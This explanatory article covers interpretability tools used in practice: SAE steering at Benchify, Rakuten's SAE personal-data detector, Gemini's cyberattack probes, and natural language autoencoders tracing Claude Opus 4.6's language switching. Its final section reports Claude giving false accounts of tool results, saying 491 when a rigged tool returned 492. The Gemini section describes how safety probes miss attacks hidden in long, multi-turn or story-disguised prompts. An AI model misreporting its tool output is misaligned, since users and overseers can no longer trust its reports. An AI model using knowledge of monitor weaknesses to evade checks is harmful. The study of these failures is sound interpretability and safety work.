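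### Throwing the bad tests away

The strongest objection to the case study is that developers could filter out the regexes without knowing anything about the model's internals. If software can count the regexes in a test, it can also reject any test that contains one and ask the model for another, which is called rejection sampling, or resampling. Python programs normally use regexes through a module called "re", so the check could be a few lines long. Resampling has no side effects on the tests it keeps, since the unmodified model could have written every one of them, and it removes every regex that the check can recognise.

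The cost is extra attempts. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts per success is:

1 / (1 − p)

With k independent constraints that each fail at the same rate, it becomes:

1 / (1 − p)ᵏ

A participant in the discussion of the case study used this calculation to defend steering. The table gives the participant's four figures, along with a row for a 50% failure rate:

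| Failure rate for each constraint | Attempts with one constraint | Attempts with twenty constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 2 | About 1 million |

Reducing each constraint's failure rate from 10% to 1% would save seven attempts per usable test with twenty constraints, but only a tenth of an attempt with one. Benchify's prompt apparently worked well enough for everything except regexes, so the company was in the one-constraint case, where resampling adds few attempts. Steering against twenty behaviours would also require twenty interventions in the same model, each with its own false alarms.

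Resampling looks worse if the model uses regexes most of the time. At a failure rate of 80% it takes five attempts on average, and at 95% it takes twenty. Another participant suggested that this might be the obstacle for Benchify. Even then, a company could combine resampling with steering. If steering reduced the failure rate from 80% to 20%, resampling would need 1.25 attempts on average, and the accepted tests would contain no regexes that the check could find. The steering would still have to preserve the quality of the tests.

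Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, had proposed a simpler version to the team. The software would check the output about every 100 tokens. If it found a regex, it would go back 100 tokens, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and let it continue. Pai answered that this was a reasonable baseline, but that resampling took a lot of compute and inserting the comment usefully would be hard. He added that repeating the instruction just before generation hadn't helped, but called this very circumstantial evidence.

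Neither point is decisive. Going back 100 tokens in a test of 1,000 tokens repeats a tenth of the work, and another participant noted that the extra computation should be small if the software stores its earlier results. Unlike a repeated instruction in the prompt, an inserted comment appears only after the model has started to go wrong, so it doesn't compete with the other instructions the rest of the time. Conmy's proposal is in effect conditional prompting, which makes it a fairer comparison for conditional steering than a prompt that is always there.

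Karvonen conceded that rejection sampling was a strong baseline that the team had not considered, and suspected that it would perform well on this task. But he agreed with Marks that the software would probably have to regenerate whole blocks of code, because by the time a model writes a line with a regex, the code before it is often already written for that approach. It may, for instance, lack a variable or an imported module that another solution would need. For the same reason, a feature is useful for steering only if it fires before the model starts writing the regex.

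By then the team was looking for tasks at other companies, especially ones where software cannot measure success by matching strings. Karvonen thought steering was most likely to be practical for these tasks. But the researchers would need another way to score the results, and any scoring method that is practical to run on every output can also filter out bad ones. Steering has the clearest advantage when scoring requires a person or an expensive model, or when there is no time for a second attempt.

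### No route into production

Marks asked whether Benchify would use the method. Karvonen said that it had not gone into production, and the team had left it as a case study because Benchify was prioritizing parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. The company therefore set the method aside because of its priorities rather than any failure, and it did not test the method on customers' code.

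The demonstration would have needed more engineering anyway. It used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which makes it easy to alter activations but runs models much more slowly than vLLM, a program built for serving them to many users. One participant suggested adding an almost empty layer to the model, with a neuron that detects the feature and writes the correction into the residual stream. Serving software could then run the result as an ordinary model with one more layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the extra layer would add about 3% to the computation per token.

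Tilde Research published the code and the Llama SAEs so that others could reproduce the results, but no further deployment or independent replication seems to have followed. Hao and colleagues still cited the case study in 2025 as an early sign of steering in real-world applications, along with a general-purpose programming interface from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire has since deprecated both the interface and its SAE demonstration, according to a February 2026 note on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

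In later research, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes an influential benchmark result in which SAEs steered worse than simple baselines. The closest successor to the regex repair is a demonstration in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. One of these models mixed Chinese into an answer that should have been in English. The researchers ranked the SAE features by how active they were on the faulty answer and found a strong feature for Chinese. With that feature suppressed, the model answered in English. They showed this on a single bad answer and did not change the released model. Chinese characters are even easier for software to detect than regexes, so here too the method would have to beat resampling.

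## Detecting personal data in customer messages at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce and technology company, uses an SAE in production, whereas the regex repair never reached Benchify's product. Rakuten runs a platform of AI agents, and its customers may type names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses into their messages. The company wanted to remove these details before passing the messages on, so it worked with Goodfire on a detector, which the two companies describe in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The detector addresses a problem that Rakuten already knew about, rather than a malfunction in a language model.

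### What the detector had to do

According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the two companies began working together in 2024, and one aim was to keep customers' personal data from reaching the outside companies whose models Rakuten uses. The detector had to work in English and Japanese and be efficient enough to run on every message. It also had to find nearly all personal data, because missing an address does more harm than removing a harmless word by mistake.

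Rakuten needed to classify each token, not just each message as a whole, so that software could cut out the personal details and leave the rest. In Latent Space's interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Mark Bissell of Goodfire said that the way Japanese text splits into tokens had caused many bugs. Japanese has no spaces between words, so it is harder to tell where a name ends.

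To avoid training on customers' personal data, Goodfire trained every method on synthetic messages written by language models, and the companies used real messages only for testing. This created a distribution shift, meaning that the training data differed from the data the methods would be used on. Real messages varied more in format and length, and contained the types of personal data in different proportions.

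Goodfire reports that Rakuten deployed the detector, and calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. Its October 2025 report gives no launch date, but Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space in February 2026 that the detector had gone live a few months earlier and was checking all user queries every day.

### One message, from tokens to a decision

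The detector uses a classifier to examine the activations of a sidecar model, rather than those of the model that answers the customer. The sidecar is smaller and processes the same message only to provide these activations. It is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Goodfire first trained an SAE on the residual stream at the end of layer 12, using English and Japanese web text. The SAE has 32,768 features, eight times as many as the activation has dimensions. The researchers then froze it and trained a classifier on its features. For each token, the calculation is:

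h = the sidecar's activation at layer 12

z = TopK(hE)

p = classifier(z)

E is the SAE's encoder, and TopK keeps only the strongest features. The detector doesn't need the decoder because it doesn't have to reconstruct the activation. The output p is one of five labels: personal name, address, phone, email or none.

Suppose a customer writes "Please deliver it to Hana Mori". The sidecar reads the message, in chunks of at most 128 tokens if it is long, and the SAE converts each activation into features. With invented features and strengths, three of the tokens might look like this:

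| Token | Active features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| deliver | Delivery request 3.2 | None |
| Hana | Given name 4.1, delivery request 0.8 | Personal name |
| Mori | Surname 3.6, Japanese place 1.1 | Personal name |

"Mori" can be a surname, a place name or the Japanese word for forest. By layer 12, attention has brought in information from "Hana", which makes the surname reading more likely.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each token's label. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the surname feature is above 1.5. If 240 of 300 trees vote for a personal name, 40 for an address and 20 for none, the token gets the label "personal name". Software can then replace both parts of the name with a placeholder before the message goes any further.

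### The SAE against simpler detectors

Goodfire compared the SAE classifier with probes on raw activations, attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token), and DeBERTa, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. The main measure was recall, the share of personal details that a method finds. An exact match required the right boundaries, while a partial match required only that the method label at least half of an item's tokens as personal data of any kind. An eight-token address therefore counts as a partial match even if four of its tokens remain visible.

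The researchers tested the methods on synthetic messages like the training data, on a mixture that included synthetic messages closer to real ones in format, and on real messages from Rakuten. The SAE classifier beat both kinds of probe overall, most clearly on the real messages. Probes on raw activations generalised worst from synthetic to real data. Attention probes generalised better, but still not as well as the SAE classifier.

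The SAE classifier did as well as DeBERTa on exact matches but worse on partial ones, although DeBERTa is much smaller than the sidecar. Goodfire concedes that a fine-tuned model is sometimes the better choice. It argues that a company using the sidecar can add more classifiers to the same activations at almost no extra cost, while each new task would require training the fine-tuned model further or adding another model. If running the sidecar cost as much as running twenty small models, sharing it across tasks would start to save money at about twenty tasks.

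The researchers also compared the SAE classifier with language models prompted to do the same job. At comparable accuracy, the classifier cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire's customer story instead gives a range of 15 to 500 times cheaper. The saving comes from using a small model without generating text, so a probe on raw activations would save just as much.

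Prompting the sidecar itself to find the personal data gave an F1 score of 51%, against 96% for the SAE classifier. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gap is weak evidence for SAEs in particular, since the classifier had training examples and the prompted model didn't. Goodfire's report also doesn't specify whether the two scores come from synthetic or real messages. And F1 can obscure missed personal details, the errors that mattered most to Rakuten. A detector with 99% recall and 93% precision has an F1 score of 96%, as does one with 93% recall and 99% precision, but the second misses seven times as many personal details.

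### Do published tests underrate SAEs?

Most academic comparisons favour ordinary probes over SAE classifiers. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for example, probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Goodfire argues that such tests may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data that closely resembles the training data. A company that has to train on synthetic messages has neither clean labels nor training data that closely resembles the messages it will classify.

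The researchers deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data, for example by marking an address as a phone number. SAE classifiers generally did better than activation probes at every level of error. On synthetic data, they also did better in Japanese alone and in Japanese and English together, but not in English alone. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese.

Goodfire suggests other reasons for its unusual result. Its task was to label tokens rather than whole prompts, and its SAE had 8 features per activation dimension, while most SAEs in earlier studies had 32. The smaller number of features probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the SAE in the Japanese-only test had 32 per dimension and still beat the activation probes.

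The choice of classifier may also have helped the SAE. A decision tree usually splits the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE features, where one number may represent one concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is spread over many numbers. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which can combine all the numbers, and kept whichever classifier worked best for each method. The attention probes can combine them too, and they still did worse than the SAE on real messages, so the choice of classifier probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

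Deng told Latent Space that probes on raw activations had beaten SAE classifiers in many of Goodfire's projects, including work on hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. She attributed the SAE advantage at Rakuten to noisy data and said that SAEs had not had the same advantage where the data was good. This fits the label experiments and suggests that an engineer with good labels should start with a probe on raw activations.

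### Who has checked the result

Goodfire sells interpretability services, and a success at a company as large as Rakuten is valuable advertising. Rakuten employees co-wrote the study, so the customer endorses the findings, but an outside group cannot repeat the decisive test without Rakuten's private messages.

Saito and Hirate (2025) described Rakuten's safeguards separately in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, a presentation on AI safety at the company, given to a Japanese government panel. They show a system that checks messages for private data, attempts to manipulate the model, and toxic content. The system can stop a message and records each decision on a monitoring platform. The presentation confirms that Rakuten screens for names, email addresses and phone numbers, but does not mention Goodfire or SAEs. It also cites a Rakuten patent for masking personal data in customers' messages, with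 an application number from 2023, the year before the partnership began. Rakuten therefore had another method available, and neither account compares it with the SAE classifier.

### Gemini's probes and the million-token prompt

Google DeepMind has used activation monitoring in a much larger product, Gemini, without SAEs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, though the paper doesn't specify which design is in use. These probes use activations from the model that answers the user, so they add very little computation.

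The probes worked reasonably well on short prompts but failed when the researchers hid an attack request among entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A simple linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack score +5 each and the other 80 tokens in the prompt score −1 each. The average is 0.2, just above a threshold of zero, so the probe detects the attack. If the prompt also contains 100,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average falls to almost −1 and the probe misses the attack, even though the attack's tokens still score +5.

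One remedy, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, is to use the highest score instead of the average. It caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms, because every extra token is another chance for a stray high score. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, a prompt of 100 tokens would set off a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. The design the researchers selected for further study takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single stray token matters less.

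| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window design achieved a similar result using only short training prompts.

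*Speculative Probing* (2026) tested MultiMax on personal data in a small outside check. The researchers inserted personal details into half of a set of long documents and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to identify those documents. A probe on a single averaged vector was right 72% of the time, while MultiMax made no errors. The test set had only 100 documents, so that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

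Goodfire's detector avoids much of the length problem by working in short chunks. This works because a phone number is usually recognisable from the words around it, but an attack spread over several turns of a conversation may not be recognisable from a short chunk. The selected Gemini probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, missed 13.51% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.65% of the disguised ones.

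Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and the language model for uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone. They also report that a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide. They don't claim to have solved the problem of people deliberately evading the probes.

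### Monitoring is not diagnosis

Both systems detect content that people defined in advance. Rakuten's classifier has four categories of personal data, so it has no label for a passport number or a medical condition. Gemini's probe can flag a request for an attack but cannot show why the model might comply with it. In debugging, these tools can detect a known problem, but locating and tracing its cause requires other methods.

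SAE features could still help engineers debug the detector. If it missed certain phone numbers, they could compare the features active on those numbers with those active on numbers it caught. The missed numbers might, for example, be written in the full-width digits common in Japanese text, and the phone-number feature might not fire on them. In that case, the engineers would add synthetic messages with full-width digits, retrain the classifier and measure its recall on real messages again. Goodfire found the classifier's features easy to interpret in early investigations, but left their use in debugging to future work.

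## Claude Opus 4.6 answering English questions in other languages

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a case in which someone wrote in English at 3 AM that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and that they felt like dying. The model replied in Russian, which the person may not have been able to read.

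Anthropic's researchers traced the behaviour to a probable cause in the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the idea came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in sentences.

Before the general release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic let a small group of outside customers try early versions. Their feedback mentioned occasional language switching, a failure nobody had planted. The system card doesn't specify whether the customers used the same versions as the researchers, who studied transcripts from early training checkpoints.

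### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA has two models. The activation verbalizer writes a description of a single activation, and the activation reconstructor uses only that description to recreate the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged. Researchers can't grade the description directly because nobody knows the correct one, but they can measure how closely the recreated activation matches the original.

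The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and software replaces the placeholder's usual vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.6. It processes the description, and a small trained layer converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

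If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This compares the loss with the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Suppose there are four activations, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so always guessing it gives a squared error of 1 for each activation. If the reconstructor turns the description of (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.2), the squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. If the other three have the same error, the FVE is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

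Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because language models don't normally receive activations from late layers as input. The researchers therefore cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a model would be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

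The second stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the summaries. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction receive a higher reward. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. Ordinary supervised training improves the reconstructor at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start version. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, and each doubling of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount.

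The loss does not reward a description for being readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as their FVE rose.

### "Russian" before "vodka"

Section 6.3.3 of the system card describes the first investigation and calls the tool that produced the readings an "activation oracle". The tool was probably an early NLA, because it generated 256 tokens of free text about each activation and Anthropic promised to describe its training later. The later paper uses "activation oracle" for a different tool, which answers a researcher's questions about an activation.

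At "next", the sixth word of the 3 AM message, the tool's text already included the claim that "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", the tool described a message in "broken English, likely translated from Russian". The word "vodka" could not have produced either description, because it comes later, as the thirteenth word, and an activation in a transformer like this depends only on the current token and earlier ones.

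Anthropic also checked an SAE trained on a middle layer of the model. A feature for Russia, which made "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely as output, began to fire at "next" too. This corroboration is useful because an SAE only applies a fixed calculation to the activation, so it cannot produce a made-up explanation as a language model can. The feature's label is still a hypothesis, but the feature's effect on the output words supports it.

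Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This test requires access to the model but not to its activations. It rules out the simplest explanation, that one stereotypically Russian word triggered the switch, but the rest of the wording could still have done so. A stronger test would rewrite the message in idiomatic American English without changing its content. If the model then answered in English, the phrasing would be the likely trigger.

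The researchers also examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They ran the tool on every token and searched its output for the names of languages. In each transcript, the language the model later used appeared persistently, long before the first foreign word of the answer. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

Random mentions by the verbalizer can't explain this pattern, because picking one of the five languages at random for each transcript would match all five answers only about once in 3,125 tries. But the verbalizer is a copy of the same model, so it might detect the same hints about a writer's background even if those hints didn't cause the switch.

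All five transcripts came from cases where the model switched languages. An engineer would also want readings from similar prompts that it answered in English. If "Russian" appears just as often in those, the model probably makes such guesses about many users without harm, and something else must explain the answers in the wrong language.

### From the readings to the training data

The early, persistent references to a foreign language led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in a set of training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data that fitted this description.

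Such data would have this effect because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the answer that accompanies each prompt. A translated prompt often keeps traces of its original language, such as an unusual word order or a missing article. If the answer is in that language, the model can predict it better by using those traces to infer the prompt's original language.

Suppose 1,000 training prompts share an awkward turn of phrase, and 100 of them have Russian answers by mistake. A model that fits this data closely will answer in Russian about 10% of the time when a prompt contains that phrase, even if the user has never spoken Russian. This would also explain why the early versions of Opus 4.6 switched languages only sometimes.

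Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), states that the training data caused the behaviour, but the evidence in the paper is somewhat weaker than that claim. The researchers predicted an unusual fault in the data and then found it, which is much better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. But they report no experiment in which they corrected the examples, retrained the model and counted the switches again. Xiao and Aranguri ran that kind of test on OLMo 2, and some of the harmful answers remained after they corrected the data they suspected. Without such a test, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the faulty examples explain all of the switching or only part of it.

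The researchers might also have found the examples without an NLA. They could have used language-detection software to search the training data for English prompts paired with answers in another language. This would take little compute, but someone would have to filter out legitimate examples, such as requests for a translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't compare the NLA with this baseline, so the case shows that an NLA can lead researchers to the right data but not that they needed one.

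They argue that a tool for answering specific questions would have been less useful, because it is hard to imagine what question would have led to the same observation. This is not entirely convincing, since their own examples of questions for such a tool include "What language is this text in?" They argue more convincingly that asking whether the user is Russian gives the tool an answer to repeat, whereas an NLA mentions Russian without that hint.

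Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a second behaviour that an NLA helped them trace to training data. In training, Opus 4.6 would sometimes work out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24 and then repeatedly give 48, in increasingly frustrated-sounding text. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review of the card, explains that the training had rewarded 48, the wrong answer. The researchers already suspected mislabelled problems before they used the NLA, whereas in the language-switching case the NLA helped them form their hypothesis.

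### Whether one model's text can describe another's activations

Unlike a linear probe or an SAE, the verbalizer is a full language model with knowledge from its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. For instance, if an activation represented only late-night drinking, the verbalizer might add Russia. It receives only the activation, not the prompt, which limits such inferences but does not prevent them.

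To test whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses, the researchers edited them and steered the model with the result. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's text already referred to a rabbit, the rhyme that the model would go on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words such as "carrot" and "habit". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then steered the model at that single token:

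h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At high enough strength, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The method worked about half the time, and some of the other poems were odd. Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, although Claude Haiku 3.5 did when they used an NLA at a better layer.

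The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might have promoted that word even if the original reading was wrong. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did when steered with a random direction, even though the edit didn't specify which number to give. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

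They report no such intervention for the language switching. They could have changed "Russian" to "American" in the NLA's text at "next" and counted how often the model answered in English. That would have linked the early readings to the wrong-language answers more directly than the champagne test, which changed only the prompt.

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which the ordinary meaning of the words no longer matters. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the paper, attributes this to the penalty for drifting from the warm start and warns that an NLA trained without that penalty might behave differently.

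According to the same commentary, the style of the descriptions comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the warm-start summaries in response to a prompt about what a model must be "thinking". That prompt is part of the reason an NLA's text can read like a record of private thoughts.

### Themes, details and repetition

NLAs often make false claims. These confabulations are easy to recognise when they concern the prompt, because anyone can compare them with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim, then judge whether it was true and how specific it was. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a later test of the method, reported that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

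The false claims were usually related to the passage. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. The researchers therefore read NLA output for its themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. To test whether recurrence was a useful sign, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more often true.

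An example with invented rates shows how much repetition might help. Suppose that 60% of true claims recur at neighbouring tokens, but only 20% of false ones do. Among claims about themes that recur, the share that are true would rise from 64% to:

(0.64 × 0.6) / (0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.2) = 84%

For details it would rise from 24% to about 49%, so a repeated detail would still be as likely to be false as true.

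The language readings do well by these standards because they named a broad property of the text, recurred over long stretches and matched the SAE feature. The claim that the message was "likely translated from Russian" was more specific, and so more likely to be a confabulation, but it pointed most directly to the faulty data. The researchers could safely use this uncertain clue because they could check it against the training examples.

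These accuracy rates apply only to claims about the text. A claim that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker is about the model itself, and nobody knows how often such claims are true. Repetition across tokens may also be weaker evidence for these claims, because a verbalizer that tends to add a particular false detail would add it at many tokens.

The reconstruction score is a weak check on false claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, even as the reconstructions improved.

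*How robust are natural language autoencoders* takes this problem further. Its experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed what Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from the NLA's output within the first 12% of training, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were supposed to be false throughout:

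| Measure | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found almost equally good reconstructions from an NLA whose claims were nearly all false. This may be because the useful information is in a small part of the text. Even in the false summaries, Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, reached an FVE of 0.67.

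These experiments used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's standard setup. Even the normally trained NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages probably don't carry over. The finding that better reconstruction doesn't reliably mean truer claims seems to be more general, since the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, and much more accurate claims. A high FVE is therefore not a good reason to accept an NLA's reading. In the language case, the SAE feature and the training data are better reasons.

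### A tool for short passages

NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors, or about 576 processor-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing all the activations in a 50-token message, about the length of the one about vodka, takes about 25,000 generated tokens. A 10,000-token transcript takes five million, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

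An engineer would therefore first find the bad answers with methods that take less compute than an NLA. For language switching, software can compare the language of each prompt with that of its answer, and the engineer needs to run an NLA only on the mismatches. The choice of layer also matters, because an NLA describes activations from one layer and may miss information that is clearer at another.

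Outsiders cannot repeat the investigation, because Anthropic has not released the early checkpoints or the faulty examples. The company has published its training code and NLAs for several open models, which people can try on Neuronpedia. Another group could use these to test the explanation by fine-tuning an open model on translated prompts with untranslated answers, and checking whether the model starts to switch languages and whether the NLA's readings show the same early signs.

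### No published evidence of a repair

According to Anthropic's publications, the failure occurred in early versions of the model. Bleeding Edge AI instead wrote that Anthropic had used NLAs to diagnose and "ship a fix for" a bug in the model that paying customers were running. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the cues about the user's language spurious, and nothing in the 3 AM message shows where its writer came from. MindStudio, however, described English-speaking Russian users whose native language Claude had inferred correctly.

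The system card, the paper and the announcement don't state whether Anthropic corrected the faulty examples or how often the released model switches languages. The card gives no cause for the switching. The paper, published on 7 May 2026, three months after the release, attributes it to training data. The researchers may have found the faulty examples before the release and removed them, or found them too late to affect Opus 4.6.

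The failure could also have faded without a targeted fix, as Anthropic reports for another problem in the same part of the system card. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment on AI behaviour. The final model did this much less often, although Anthropic had taken no specific action against it. The tool's readings still contained references to Jones Foods when the final model's answers did not, so the fact that a symptom has disappeared doesn't prove that its internal cause has gone.

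Anecdotes from users are also inconclusive. In a discussion of *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, one reader pointed to an English answer from Claude that ended with a postscript in Chinese. The recipient replied that they were learning Chinese and had set Claude to use it by default.

A larger test of the released model would be more informative. Someone could send it several thousand English prompts translated from other languages, none of them requesting an answer in another language, and count how often it switches out of English. If the model switched on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one switch. Even if it never did, the test would not show whether Anthropic had corrected the data or later training had covered up its effect.

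## Claude models that misreported what they had done

In automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes claimed a tool had returned the expected result when it had returned something wrong or surprising. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as one that runs code, and its output becomes part of the model's input. In an automated audit, another AI model puts the one under test into many invented situations and looks for bad behaviour.

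The model might have answered from its own calculation and ignored the tool, or it might have set out to deceive the user. The false report looks the same either way, but a developer would respond differently to each cause. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked at the model's activations.

### A tool that returned 492

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The model had been instructed to report results accurately and told that, for security reasons, the user could not see the tool's output.

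The user got the right number and a false account of where it came from. The same behaviour would do more harm if the tool were reading a bank balance or checking whether a program worked. The researchers deliberately introduced the fault in the tool, but nobody trained the model to respond this way.

Customers may also have encountered the false tool reports. The system card describes the final version of Opus 4.6 unless it specifies otherwise, although some of its examples come from earlier versions. It limits the language switching to earlier versions but gives no such limit for the false tool reports. It also doesn't state how often the false reports occurred or describe a fix.

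### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces one output on one prompt. The researchers choose the token they want to explain, here the answer 491. They run the model and record which features are active at each earlier token. For Opus 4.6 they used features from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE except that its features can span several layers.

They then work backwards from the answer. For each feature, they use gradients to estimate how much it contributed to the answer's score:

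contribution = feature strength × change in score per unit of strength

They repeat the calculation for the features that fed into those features, until the links reach the prompt's tokens. This produces far too many links to read, so they drop the weak ones and group features that have similar roles.

The table uses invented numbers to show the last step of the 491 case. In this example, each unit of a feature that reaches the answer's position adds 2 to the score of the matching number. The attention weight is the share of the feature that reaches that position.

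| Feature | Active on | Strength | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 91" | The question | 4 | 0.6 | 4 × 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 for 491 |
| "Ends in 92" | The tool's output | 5 | 0.2 | 5 × 0.2 × 2 = 2.0 for 492 |

The "ends in 92" feature is stronger but has less effect on the answer. The score for 491 is 2.8 higher, which gives it a probability of about 94% if only these two numbers are possible.

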